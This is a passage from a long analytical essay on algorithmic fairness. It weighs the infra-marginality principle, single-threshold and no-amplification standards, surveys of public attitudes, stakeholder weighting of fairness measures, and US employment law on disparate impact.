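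Liu, Molinari and Velez can estimate more if refused applicants would have repaid as often as borrowers with the same recorded traits. This assumption fails if loan officers relied on something missing from the records. The method also requires the bank to have lent to at least some applicants of every kind. A bank that strictly applies a single threshold never lends to anyone below it, so its own records can't be used to estimate how often those people would have repaid.

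## Is the principle conservative or neutral?

With better records, a bank could learn the true size of the repayment gap between two groups, but not whether the gap is fair. Foulds and Pan argue that people who reject demographic parity because of infra-marginality have already assumed that the gap is fair, and that this assumption is typical of the political right. A defender of the single threshold can answer that it is neutral because it treats everyone at the same risk the same way. The two sides disagree about society, but they also use "conservative" and "neutral" in several senses.

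### What the two words can mean

A standard could be conservative because the political right tends to favor it, because it preserves the present distribution of loans or jail time, or because it gives a low estimate of bias. A standard could be neutral because it treats groups alike, because people can apply it without taking a view on why groups differ, or because it leaves inequality unchanged. Preserving the present distribution is much the same as leaving inequality unchanged, so a critic can call a standard conservative and a defender can call it neutral because of the same property.

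| | Single-threshold standard | No-amplification standard |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves present disparities? | No, it can widen or narrow them | It allows them but does not require them |
| Gives a low estimate of bias? | Not consistently | Yes, compared with demographic parity |
| Treats groups alike? | Yes, at the same risk score | Not always, since it can call for separate thresholds |
| Needs a view on why groups differ? | No | No, if the baseline is the recorded disparity |

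Using a single threshold does little to preserve the status quo. In the lending example above, the threshold widened the gap when the bank set it at 50% and removed the gap when the bank set it at 40%. A police force with a double standard would have to change its behavior to apply a single threshold.

"Conservative" suits the no-amplification standard better. Foulds and colleagues measure amplification as ε₂ − ε₁, where ε₁ is the disparity in the original dataset and ε₂ is the whole disparity in a system's decisions; since ε₁ is never negative, amplification never exceeds ε₂. They call the measure politically conservative because it "does not seek to correct unfairness in the original dataset". But the standard sets only an upper limit on disparity, so a bank that shrinks a gap also meets it.

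Whether the political right favors either standard is a question about people's opinions. Foulds and Pan observe that the left tends to attribute disparities to unfair processes, while the right tends to see society as already a level playing field. They may be right, but a person can apply a single threshold without believing that society is a level playing field.

### The charge against infra-marginality

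Foulds and Pan find two assumptions in the objection to parity. One is that a person's risk score measures how much that person deserves the outcome, since the objection treats a consistent threshold on the scores as fair. The other is that the groups' risk distributions differ for legitimate reasons. Given both, they say, it is logical to infer that outcome rates "can and should differ" between groups, because

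P(outcome | group) = average of r(x) over the group's members

where r(x) is the risk of a person with features x. In the first lending example, the averages are 60% for group A and 40% for group B.

The equation explains why the rates can differ without any assumptions about desert or legitimacy. It would give the same 60% and 40% if bad schools explained the whole gap. Only the claim that the rates should differ depends on those assumptions, and a statistician can warn that averages are a poor guide to thresholds without making that claim.

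Foulds and Pan dispute both assumptions. They answer the first by repeating the argument that oppression can lower a person's chance of success, and add that the people who record outcomes may be prejudiced. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, St George's, a hospital with a medical school, developed a program to screen applicants and adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's. The program copied the panel's preferences and gave women and members of racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, so its scores did not measure what applicants deserved.

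Foulds and Pan use prison as an example to challenge the assumption that differences in risk between groups are legitimate. If courts unfairly jail members of one group more often, and repeated jail terms make people more likely to offend, then the group's higher risk is real but has an unfair cause.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the charge in December 2025. They describe infra-marginality as the view that group differences come from "effort, talent, or choice", although they acknowledge in a footnote that the term was originally technical. They also turned the view into a measure, which uses a simple model limited to features the designers consider fair, such as assets and credit score. The measure pairs people from two groups who have similar scores on this model, then compares the main system's predictions for each pair.

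They took the idea from a controversy over the Apple Card. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported that the card gave him ten times his wife's credit limit, though their finances were similar. A measure that Rahman and colleagues class as conservative would therefore flag what looked like sex discrimination. Their "intersectional" version for individuals adds one step. Before matching, it shifts the disadvantaged group's scores by a constant to offset that group's disadvantage. The political disagreement is over how large that constant should be and which features count as fair.

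### What Simoiu and colleagues wrote

The charge of conservatism does not fit Simoiu and colleagues well. Their central claim is that, without discrimination, repayment rates "might differ if the two groups have different risk distributions". They define discrimination as a difference in thresholds, and when the thresholds are about equal, they conclude that search decisions are not discriminatory. They do not extend this conclusion to the schools, courts and employers that may have shaped the drivers' risks. They also treat a driver's risk as evidence of what is in the car, which has little to do with what the driver deserves.

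Their test also did not give a low estimate of discrimination against minorities. It found that officers in North Carolina searched black and Hispanic drivers on less than half the suspicion they required for white drivers. In Raleigh, the outcome test had indicated bias against white drivers, but correcting for infra-marginality changed the result to bias against black drivers.

A passage by Simoiu and colleagues gives the charge some support. They write that searches may be less burdensome for officers in heavily policed neighborhoods, "potentially justifying a lower search threshold in those areas". If police concentrate on those neighborhoods because of discrimination, this reasoning would excuse one effect of discrimination by pointing to another. But Simoiu and colleagues offer the point as a caution about their own finding of bias, and they do not argue that the concentration of police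 is fair.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* is a more natural target, since it does recommend a single threshold in many cases. But its argument is based on costs and benefits, not desert. A single threshold makes sense for diabetes screening, even though nobody deserves diabetes or a blood test. A court might detain a dangerous defendant to protect his neighbors while believing that poverty made him dangerous. The argument requires only the weaker assumption that, once the costs and benefits are fixed, a decision should depend on risk alone. Foulds and Pan's objections still apply to that assumption, because someone can think that a university should give weight to the hardship behind an applicant's grades.

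Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that makes this choice explicit. They hold that a decision rule is unfair when people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have the same statistical prospects. The principle does not determine which features those are. If an applicant's risk score justifies giving or refusing a loan, the bank with one threshold is fair, because it treats applicants with equal scores equally. If the justification is instead whether the applicant would repay, the same bank is unfair, because in the first lending example it refused 25% of the future repayers in A and 60% of those in B.

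### Judging one decision maker

Another defense is that even if society is unjust, not every institution has to correct the injustice. On this view, a fairness test should assess the conduct of one decision maker, while legislatures, schools and tax authorities deal with the causes of inequality. The philosophers Brian Hedden and Robert Long have made similar arguments, although neither sets out to defend the infra-marginality principle.

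In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden imagines giving people coins that are weighted differently, each labeled with its chance of landing heads. He then randomly assigns the people to two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
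| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions. Yet it satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, calibration. It violates the other ten, including demographic parity and error-rate parity, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden attributes many of the violations to infra-marginality, since most coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 50% and are therefore easier to predict.

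He concludes that when a fair algorithm has unjust effects, the fault may lie in society's background conditions, and the best remedy may be to change them. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. He thinks a city would do better to keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners than to abandon the charge or add complicated exemptions. For algorithms, his remedies include reparations, criminal justice reform and even separate risk thresholds for different groups, a program few people would call conservative.

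Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and influences the features that an algorithm uses, but he replies that one clear case is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. He also considers people who got their features unfairly before being randomly assigned to rooms, and concludes that the algorithm still isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. But random assignment guarantees that the earlier injustice had nothing to do with the rooms, so the example gives less guidance when injustice depends on group membership.

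In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply she wrote with three colleagues. They hold that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The two cases certainly differ, since each coin is labeled with its own chance of heads, while a tool like COMPAS estimates what one defendant will do from what other people did.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues more narrowly against treating unequal false positive rates as unfair. A teacher grades two sections of a class, and in both, 20% of the papers she marks as B deserve an A. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. She gives 10 Bs, and 2 are mistakes. In the second, 10 papers deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. She gives 20 Bs, and 4 are mistakes. She therefore wrongly gives a B to 10% of the papers that deserve an A in the first section and 40% in the second.

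Filbert, a student in the second section who got one of these wrong Bs, complains that he would have been less likely to get one in the first section. Long replies that this is not so, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way. If a group's higher false positive rate gives its members no reason to wish they belonged to another group, they have no complaint about the procedure, so it is not unfair to them.

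This is convincing for Filbert because his paper would be the same in either section. A black defendant, however, can't assume that his arrest record would be the same if he had been white. If the second section had a worse teacher, Filbert too would have reason to prefer the first, but his complaint would then be about the teaching, and regrading the papers would be an odd remedy. Long's argument therefore does more to locate an injustice than to rule one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats whether some complaints concern "fairness" or "justice" as a question of terminology, and discusses them either way.

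Long also shows that error-rate parity can harm a disadvantaged group. If a government gave cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. He recommends reserving the word "bias" for miscalibrated scores and inappropriate thresholds, since otherwise almost every predictive process would count as biased in some way.

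However, the appropriate threshold need not be the same for everyone. Long shares Aziz Huq's concern that pretrial detention may do more harm when the defendant is black, which could justify a higher threshold for black defendants. He thinks the fairest course would plausibly be to abolish most pretrial detention. Like Hedden, he takes a narrow view of what makes a procedure biased and is sympathetic to large reforms.

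### The status quo as a baseline

Leaving the causes of inequality to other institutions works only if those institutions act. If none of them does, banks, employers and courts can each apply a single threshold and truthfully say that they treated everyone alike, while still passing on the disadvantages they find.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the underlying mistake "status quo neutrality". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. As Sunstein reads the case, the judges took the existing distribution of wealth and rights as natural, so they saw leaving it alone as neutral and changing it as partisan. But earlier laws had helped create that distribution.

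Someone has to decide to train an algorithm for accuracy and choose which outcome it should predict, so using a single threshold also depends on design choices. These choices can be easy to overlook when a single threshold is compared with demographic parity. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) notes that models trained for accuracy rarely satisfy demographic parity by coincidence. Designers have to enforce it, which makes it look like interference, while a single threshold looks like leaving things alone.

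Kasy and Abebe (2020) develop this criticism mathematically in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They object that leading definitions of fairness take the decision maker's own objective as the measure of merit, a point Kasy later illustrated with the company's promotions.

In one of Kasy and Abebe's examples, half the workers belong to a disadvantaged group, and half of each group is productive. The advantaged workers start with 1 unit of income and the others with 0, and a job adds 1. At first the government pays the employer to hire disadvantaged workers, so the employer hires all of them, along with the productive advantaged workers. Three-quarters of the population end up with 1 unit and a quarter with 2. When the subsidy ends, the employer hires only productive workers. The new policy is fair by Kasy and Abebe's main measure, which requires hired workers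 to be equally productive on average in each group. But a quarter of the population now has no income, and the variance of income rises from 3/16 to 1/2.

They also simulated three versions of the COMPAS scores. The first lowered each black defendant's score by one point and raised each white defendant's by one. The second used the actual scores, and the third predicted reoffending perfectly. The first two columns of figures give reoffending rates among defendants who scored above 4.

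| Scores | Reoffending, black | Reoffending, white | Average days in jail, black | Average days in jail, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% | 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 |
| Actual | 64% | 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 |

The reoffending rates of the two groups get closer from one row to the next, which counts as greater fairness. The racial gap in jail time rises from about 12 days to 23.5, then falls slightly to 23. Inequality among all defendants rises at both steps, more sharply at the second, where the range covering the middle half of defendants grows from 25 days to 60. These figures assume that the scores were as good as random among defendants with the same recorded traits, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

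We can test whose interests a policy serves by working out how much weight the decision maker would have to give each person's welfare for the policy to be best. Suppose a training program costs 10 units per person and would raise Ann's income by 20 and Ben's by 40. An agency that trains Ann but not Ben acts as if it values a unit of income at more than 0.5 when it goes to Ann and less than 0.25 when it goes to Ben. Decisions about whom to help generally imply weights like these, so a rule can treat groups alike and still favor some people's interests over others'.

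The legal theorist Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty to avoid compounding injustice. An insurer that refuses to cover women because their partners have beaten them may be right about the risk, but it makes the women suffer again because of the abuse. If Hellman is right, an institution cannot leave every past injustice for others to address, because its own accurate predictions can add to the harm.

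In her 2019 article "Bias In, Bias Out", Sandra Mayson argues that any prediction, whether by a person or a computer, projects past inequalities into the future. She mainly proposes changing how authorities respond to a high risk score, for instance by offering support instead of detention. This remedy fits surprisingly well with a defense of accurate scores. In 2021, the philosopher Tim Räz argued that common objections to demographic parity are weaker than they seem.

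These critics make a good case that a single threshold is itself a policy and needs a justification. But parity also has a baseline, equal rates, which needs a justification just as much. Long and the defenders of a single threshold offer one possible justification for it by appealing to harms and benefits, and a reader may reject their argument without accusing them of assuming that society is fair.

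Whether two groups face the same threshold depends on a prior judgment about what to measure. Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines a college whose admissions panel agrees that adversity lowered the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. The panel could then treat an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to one from the other group who scored 1600. A single threshold of 1600 on the adjusted scores would then mean raw-score thresholds of 1500 for the first group and 1600 for the second. If the panel instead attributed the difference in scores to personal choices, it would make no adjustment. Binns concludes that people who seem to disagree about fairness measures often disagree about the causes of a disparity.

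### Acting without knowing the cause

Often nobody knows the causes well enough to settle that disagreement. Foulds and Pan argue that an organization in this position should usually correct the disparity. They draw partly on American employment law, under which an employer may have to justify a disparity but does not have to justify parity. Their ethical argument compares two mistakes:

- If the organization removes a disparity that was in fact just, the harm falls on an advantaged group, and diversity improves.
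- If it leaves an unjust disparity in place, the harm falls on a disadvantaged group, and diversity does not improve.

According to one argument, correcting a just disparity damages meritocracy as much as leaving an unjust one in place. But advantaged groups generally have more resources and can bear the burden of a mistake better. So if a disparity is at least 50% likely to be unjust, correcting it does less expected harm than leaving it. The argument applies only under several conditions, including that the correction does not make the system much less accurate and that no other intervention would suit the case better.

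Let p be the probability that the disparity is unjust, L the harm of leaving an unjust disparity in place and C the harm of correcting a just one. Correction does less expected harm if

p · L > (1 − p) · C

which is the same as p > C / (C + L). If the two harms are equal, p must be above 50%. If leaving an unjust disparity does twice as much harm, p needs to be only above a third, so Foulds and Pan could have asked for less than an even chance. If correction does twice as much harm, p must be above two-thirds. The argument therefore depends heavily on the relative size of the two harms, and they do not estimate either one.

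The premise about resources is true of many advantaged groups on average, but the people who lose a place or a loan when an institution moves its thresholds are those near the threshold, who may be among the worst-off members of their group. The problem of infra-marginality therefore applies to wealth as it does to risk, since a group's average may not describe its members near the threshold.

In Kasy and Abebe's simulation, adjusting the scores by race shortened the average black defendant's time in jail by about 4 days and lengthened the average white defendant's by about 7. The harm fell on the advantaged group, as Foulds and Pan would expect, but a white man awaiting trial in Broward County is not necessarily well placed to bear it. Average jail time for all defendants also rose by 0.7 days, so the harm was not obviously smaller than the benefit.

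In other settings, much of the burden falls outside the advantaged group. As earlier examples showed, it can fall on the bank, borrowers who default, or neighbors of released defendants. When a government subsidy paid for the hiring in Kasy and Abebe's example, no worker lost a job to somebody else, and whoever funded the subsidy bore the cost.

Foulds and Pan also count greater equality as a benefit even when the original disparity was just. They support this with a thought experiment in which a parent has one toy and two children, one slightly better behaved than the other. Most people would have the children take turns. But a toy is easy to share and neither child needs it, whereas two applicants cannot take turns at one place in medical school, and the choice between them affects patients. Someone who values equality only as a remedy for injustice would not count this benefit, and so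 would require a higher probability that a disparity is unjust before correcting it.

Finally, the argument treats a disparity as wholly just or wholly unjust, but it may well be a mixture. Even if it is one or the other, correcting only part of it can be safer when we don't know which. Suppose a gap of 10 percentage points is equally likely to be entirely just or entirely unjust, and harm equals the square of the error. Removing the whole gap or none of it gives an expected harm of 50, while removing half gives 25. Foulds and Pan's guidelines allow for partial correction, since they recommend strict parity only when there is strong evidence that most of the disparity is unfair.

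## What do people judge to be fair?

Foulds and Pan associate infra-marginality with the political right. This is partly a claim about public opinion, so surveys can test it. Few researchers have asked people about the principle itself. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions, such as whether people think an algorithm should be allowed to favor a marginalized group.

### Accuracy in cancer screening

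Tong and colleagues came closest to asking about infra-marginality. Their participants imagined a hospital that uses AI to predict cancer in patients of two races, A and B. Each question gave the accuracy of two separate models, one trained only on A and the other only on B, and described how much training data there was for each race. In one question, the separate models had accuracies of 88% for A and 78% for B, and there was three times as much data for A. Participants then rated three models trained on both races, from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

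- a model with 88% accuracy for both races
- a model with 83% accuracy for both races
- a model with 88% accuracy for A and 78% for B

The 28 questions combined seven descriptions of the separate models' accuracy with four descriptions of the data. When the separate models were equally accurate, or their accuracy was unknown, participants preferred a combined model that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed by ten percentage points, the combined model that kept this gap had the highest average rating. It rated significantly higher than the model that gave both races the average accuracy. There was weaker evidence that participants preferred it to the model that raised both races to the higher accuracy, and this evidence mostly met only a looser standard of significance than usual.

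This last preference is odd, because raising B's accuracy to 88% would help patients in B without harming patients in A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants were anchoring, or judging each option by its distance from the first figures they saw. If so, they may have accepted the gap mainly because the question presented it as the starting point. That would weaken such answers as support for the no-amplification standard, because the standard also measures disparities from a baseline that somebody has to choose.

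Anchoring alone would not explain why the amount of data seemed to matter. When the race with more data also had the higher accuracy, participants' ratings of the three models did not differ significantly. When that race had the lower accuracy, participants rated the model that kept the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues infer that participants blamed the gap on unbalanced data in the first case and on one race's cancers being harder to predict in the second. This is plausible, but the researchers do not report a direct test of whether the pattern of ratings differed between the two cases.

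The sample was also small and unusual. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish. The researchers also excluded people who rushed, gave nearly the same rating throughout, or answered repeated questions inconsistently, which left 85. These exclusions remove careless answers, but they may also remove people with no settled opinion. In their statistical tests, the researchers treated the ratings of the three models as if they came from different people, although every participant rated all three.

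As evidence about the infra-marginality principle, the study is limited mainly because it used accuracy in place of base rates. Tong and colleagues worried that base rates would confuse people, so they did not show participants how common cancer was in each group. Participants also did not see what threshold the hospital used or how many patients it flagged. We therefore cannot tell from their answers whether they would support a single threshold or a limit on disparities in decisions.

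### Favoring groups that have faced discrimination

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked more directly about correcting disparities. They ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, half of whom read about an algorithm for choosing job applicants to interview and half about one for recommending bail. Some participants read that the algorithm treated similar people from all groups equally. Others read that it favored either historically marginalized or historically privileged groups among people with similar qualifications or criminal records. A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated groups.

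The researchers call these algorithms fair, affirmative and discriminatory, but did not use "affirmative" or "discriminatory" in the descriptions. The fair algorithm resembles one that meets the single-threshold standard, and the affirmative one is corrective. The table gives the differences in average fairness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Comparison | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Fair algorithm minus affirmative | 1.22 | 1.99 |
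| Affirmative algorithm minus discriminatory | 0.90 | 0.25 (not significant) |

The type of algorithm accounted for about a fifth of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and a quarter for bail. Political views mattered much less. In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants drew a sharper distinction between affirmative and discriminatory algorithms, while the most conservative rated the two about equally. This interaction accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings of fairness, trust, objectivity and support, and it was not significant in the bail experiment. In that experiment, nonwhite participants rated the affirmative algorithm more favorably than white participants did, but this effect was also small.

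Lima and colleagues' estimates imply that even the most liberal participants would be expected to rate the affirmative hiring algorithm about 1.2 points lower on fairness than the fair one, and this gap hardly changed with political views. The estimates therefore do not support, for fairness, their conclusion that liberals rated the two algorithms equally positively. Political views also did not predict ratings of the fair algorithm in either experiment, so the preference for treating similar people alike does not seem distinctively conservative.

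A third of the participants first read two paragraphs about the long history of discrimination in hiring or bail. This had no significant effect on their ratings of any algorithm, possibly because the paragraphs did not name any groups or told participants little that was new. When the researchers asked which groups were historically marginalized, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities. Someone can also believe that a group has suffered discrimination and still object to an algorithm that favors its members over similarly qualified people.

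The descriptions also didn't tell participants how many people from each group would get interviews or bail, so participants could not say whether they would accept a large disparity for the sake of equal treatment.

### Explaining why groups differ

In other experiments, the source of a disparity did affect people's judgments. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) asked impartial third parties whether to redistribute other people's earnings. They tolerated more inequality when luck gave people unequal opportunities than when it determined the outcome directly, as in a coin flip that no effort could overcome. Someone with poor opportunities might still succeed by working hard, so it is less clear how much of the result is luck. The paper suggests that people underestimate how much small differences in starting circumstances can matter. If so, people may accept a disparity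 because they misjudge its cause, which makes their acceptance weak evidence that it is fair.

Democrats and Republicans can also differ in how they respond to someone's upbringing. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), participants chose who should receive services such as housing or help with tuition. Democrats allocated almost 10% more to people who had grown up poor than to people who had grown up upper class, while Republicans showed no significant difference. But members of both parties also favored people who shared their politics, so their choices did not follow from principles of fairness alone.

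For loans, people seem to want a compromise between equality and rewarding the better applicant. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018) described two candidates with different repayment rates and three ways to divide the money between them: equally, entirely to the better candidate, or in proportion to those rates. Participants judged the proportional division fairest. This division resembles the no-amplification standard, because the ratio between the two loans equals the ratio between the repayment rates. A bank with a single threshold might lend only to the better candidate.

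Race affected some of these judgments. When one candidate's repayment rate was much higher, participants thought it fairer to give that candidate all the money than to split it equally, but only if that candidate was black. They may have been allowing for historical disadvantage. However, the experiment involved two individuals and a sum that could be divided, unlike a job or a place in medical school.

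### Trading efficiency for equality

People may be more willing to favor equal shares when groups differ in the cost of helping them rather than in merit. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2023), studied this with GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food stamps. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but reaching them through online advertisements costs more than reaching English speakers.

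In one of the advertising experiments, spending the whole daily budget on English advertisements produced about 36 applications from English speakers and 3 from Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish advertisements produced 7 from English speakers and 13 from Spanish speakers. If mixed budgets fall on a straight line between these results, as the researchers assumed, making Spanish speakers 23% of applicants would reduce total daily applications from 39 to about 31.

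The researchers then surveyed 1,532 Democrats and Republicans. Some saw the real costs, and others saw invented ones. Each participant compared pairs of budgets, which revealed the one they liked best. Among those who saw the real costs, a minority in each party preferred the budget that produced the most applications:

| Cost of reaching one Spanish speaker | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
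| Same as three English speakers | 26% | 46% |
| Same as six English speakers | 27% | 48% |

These percentages are estimates for the American population, based on about 300 participants for each row. Party predicted choices much better here than in the experiments of Lima and colleagues. With other characteristics held constant, Republicans had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing the most efficient budget. Some of this gap may reflect a preference for English speakers, because Republicans were also more likely to favor them in the invented cases where helping them was less efficient.

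The majority reversed when Koenecke and colleagues asked participants to choose between helping one Spanish speaker and helping several English speakers. Most participants in both parties chose the English speakers. The researchers think this question is a poor guide to policy because it allows only extreme answers, while many participants wanted a balance between the groups. But their main survey told participants that 23% of poor adults mainly speak Spanish, which may have suggested a target. As in the cancer study, it is hard to separate people's opinions from the figures they were given.

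Researchers have run similar surveys about free rides to court, which are meant to keep people from missing hearings and being jailed for it. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) described a place with equal numbers of black and white residents, where black residents lived farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half of the rides to go to black clients, even though more people would go to jail as a result. The survey had only 136 respondents, and preferences varied widely within each party. In a poll of 144 people in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), only 19% chose the policy that minimized jailing.

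Respondents in these surveys knew why the groups differed, and the reason did not reflect badly on anyone, since living far from a courthouse does not make a person less deserving of a ride. The surveys show some support for demographic parity in public services, but they do not show that people would want it for loans, where an applicant's chance of repaying is usually considered relevant.

### Weighting eight measures of fairness

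Since people disagree, one option is to let them negotiate. Rahman and colleagues propose a framework in which stakeholders, such as doctors and civil rights groups, assign weights to eight measures of fairness. The measures come from three choices:

- whether to compare individuals or group averages
- whether to compare only people with similar risk (infra-marginal) or to aim for parity between groups (intersectional)
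- whether to include everyone or only people who actually have the outcome

Four of the measures are therefore infra-marginal and four intersectional. Each is a ratio R of the model's average prediction for the disadvantaged group to its average prediction for the advantaged group, or an average of such ratios for matched pairs of people. A ratio of 1 means parity. Training then minimizes

prediction error − λ · (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

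where each w is the weight on one measure and λ controls how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. As written, the formula continues to reward a higher ratio after it passes 1, when the disadvantaged group is already ahead.

Rahman and colleagues tried the framework on four datasets about income, reoffending, credit and medical care. The medical task was to predict who would make at least ten visits in a year. They imagined that health care providers would want similar predictions for white and nonwhite patients who had similar physical health scores and needed frequent care. They also imagined that public health officials would want equal average predictions for the two groups. The table shows three compromises.

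| Weight on providers' measure | Providers' ratio | Officials' ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

Without any fairness term, the accuracy was about 86.6%. Moving from the first row to the last raises the officials' ratio by only 0.03 but lowers the providers' by 0.15. The officials might therefore agree to a low weight on their own measure, perhaps in return for something else. Weighting is useful for finding such bargains, and for rejecting settings that are worse for everyone. In the COMPAS data, for example, putting nearly all the weight on parity between groups made both that measure and the infra-marginal one worse. (The COMPAS results need some caution, because the network was about 97% accurate without a fairness term. The network of Foulds and colleagues reached only 70%, so this one may have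 had inputs that gave away the outcome.)

Weights cannot correct errors in the data. Medical visits can understate need, just as medical costs did in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, and a model trained to predict visits would learn this error under any of the three compromises. The infra-marginal measures also depend on the features used to match people, and Rahman and colleagues used only one feature in each dataset. For COMPAS, it was the number of prior offenses, which may reflect heavier policing of one group.

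Somebody also has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and how much influence each person has. Equal weights are not neutral, because the same change in weight can affect one measure much more than another. If one side thinks a disparity is legitimate and the other thinks discrimination caused it, a compromise may let them agree on a model, but it does not establish who is right. Rahman and colleagues based their stakeholders' preferences on their reading of the literature and left studies with real users to future work. The food stamp survey suggests those studies will be difficult, since the same people can favor equality or efficiency depending on how a researcher asks the question.

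## What does the law ask of unequal outcomes?

American employment law comes closest to the single-threshold standard. An employer may hold everyone to one standard that produces unequal results if the standard is relevant to the job and no equally good alternative would produce a smaller gap. European Union law has a similar structure, though some scholars think it calls for more correction of disparities. Neither system excuses an employer simply because its disparities are no worse than society's.

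U.S. federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the rules on unequal outcomes since April 2025, but Congress has not changed the underlying employment statute.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. It prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies to decisions based on accurate group statistics as well as to those based on prejudice. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles utility that made women pay about 15% more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics were correct, but the utility could not charge an individual woman more because of an average for her sex.

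Title VII therefore conflicts with the single-threshold standard when accurate risk scores depend on a protected trait. It conflicts more directly with separate thresholds, because since 1991 it has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race or sex. If an employer's single threshold widens a gap, as the bank's did in the lending example, the employer cannot shrink the gap by lowering the cutoff for one group.

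Foulds and Pan explain that disparate impact occurs when the same procedure applies to everyone but affects protected groups differently on average. It can be unlawful even if nobody intended it.

### A hiring case, step by step

Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) uses a requirement to lift 100 pounds to illustrate disparate impact on women. Suppose a warehouse hires only people who meet this requirement, and 120 of 200 male applicants (60%) and 15 of 100 female applicants (15%) do.

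A rejected applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Federal agencies have long used the 80% (or four-fifths) rule described above, which comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as a rough guide. Here the ratio of pass rates is only 25%.

The four-fifths rule is only a crude guide. An employer who hires 95% of male applicants and 80% of female applicants passes it, with a ratio of 84%, despite rejecting women four times as often as men. The rule is also a benchmark test, which compares hiring rates, so a low ratio may only mean that the employer applied one reasonable standard to groups with different qualifications.

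The employer can make that argument at the next step, by proving that the requirement is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The requirement may be lawful despite the large disparity if warehouse workers regularly lift 100-pound crates, but it is much harder to defend if no crate weighs more than 50 pounds.

Even a justified requirement is unlawful if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Suppose the crates weigh 100 pounds, but the warehouse already has lifting equipment that anyone able to lift 50 pounds can operate as quickly as a stronger worker. If 90% of the men and 75% of the women could pass a 50-pound test, the women's pass rate would rise to 83% of the men's. The applicant would have a good case for the easier test.

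With an algorithm, looking for an alternative means searching many possible models for one that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap. Liu, Molinari and Velez have developed a statistical test for whether such a model exists. The test allows for selective labels, a problem employers also face because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Pointing to society's disparities

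Under Title VII, the employer would have to justify the warehouse's lifting requirement even if its hiring only reflects the fact that men are stronger on average. If 60% of the men and 15% of the women who apply can lift 100 pounds, the requirement adds nothing to the existing disparity in that ability, so the no-amplification standard would find no bias.

The Supreme Court established this in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, in North Carolina, had begun requiring a high school diploma and passing test scores for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. A diploma requirement would reproduce that disparity without increasing it. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly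 related to doing the job well.

Whether Duke Power amplified a disparity depends on the baseline. It did not amplify the disparity relative to the gap in diplomas, but it may have done so a great deal relative to the gap in ability to do the job. The decision is therefore somewhat similar to the approach of Yeom and Tschantz, who measure amplification against real qualifications. But the law doesn't cap disparities at that baseline, since a job-related cutoff can be lawful even if it widens the gap.

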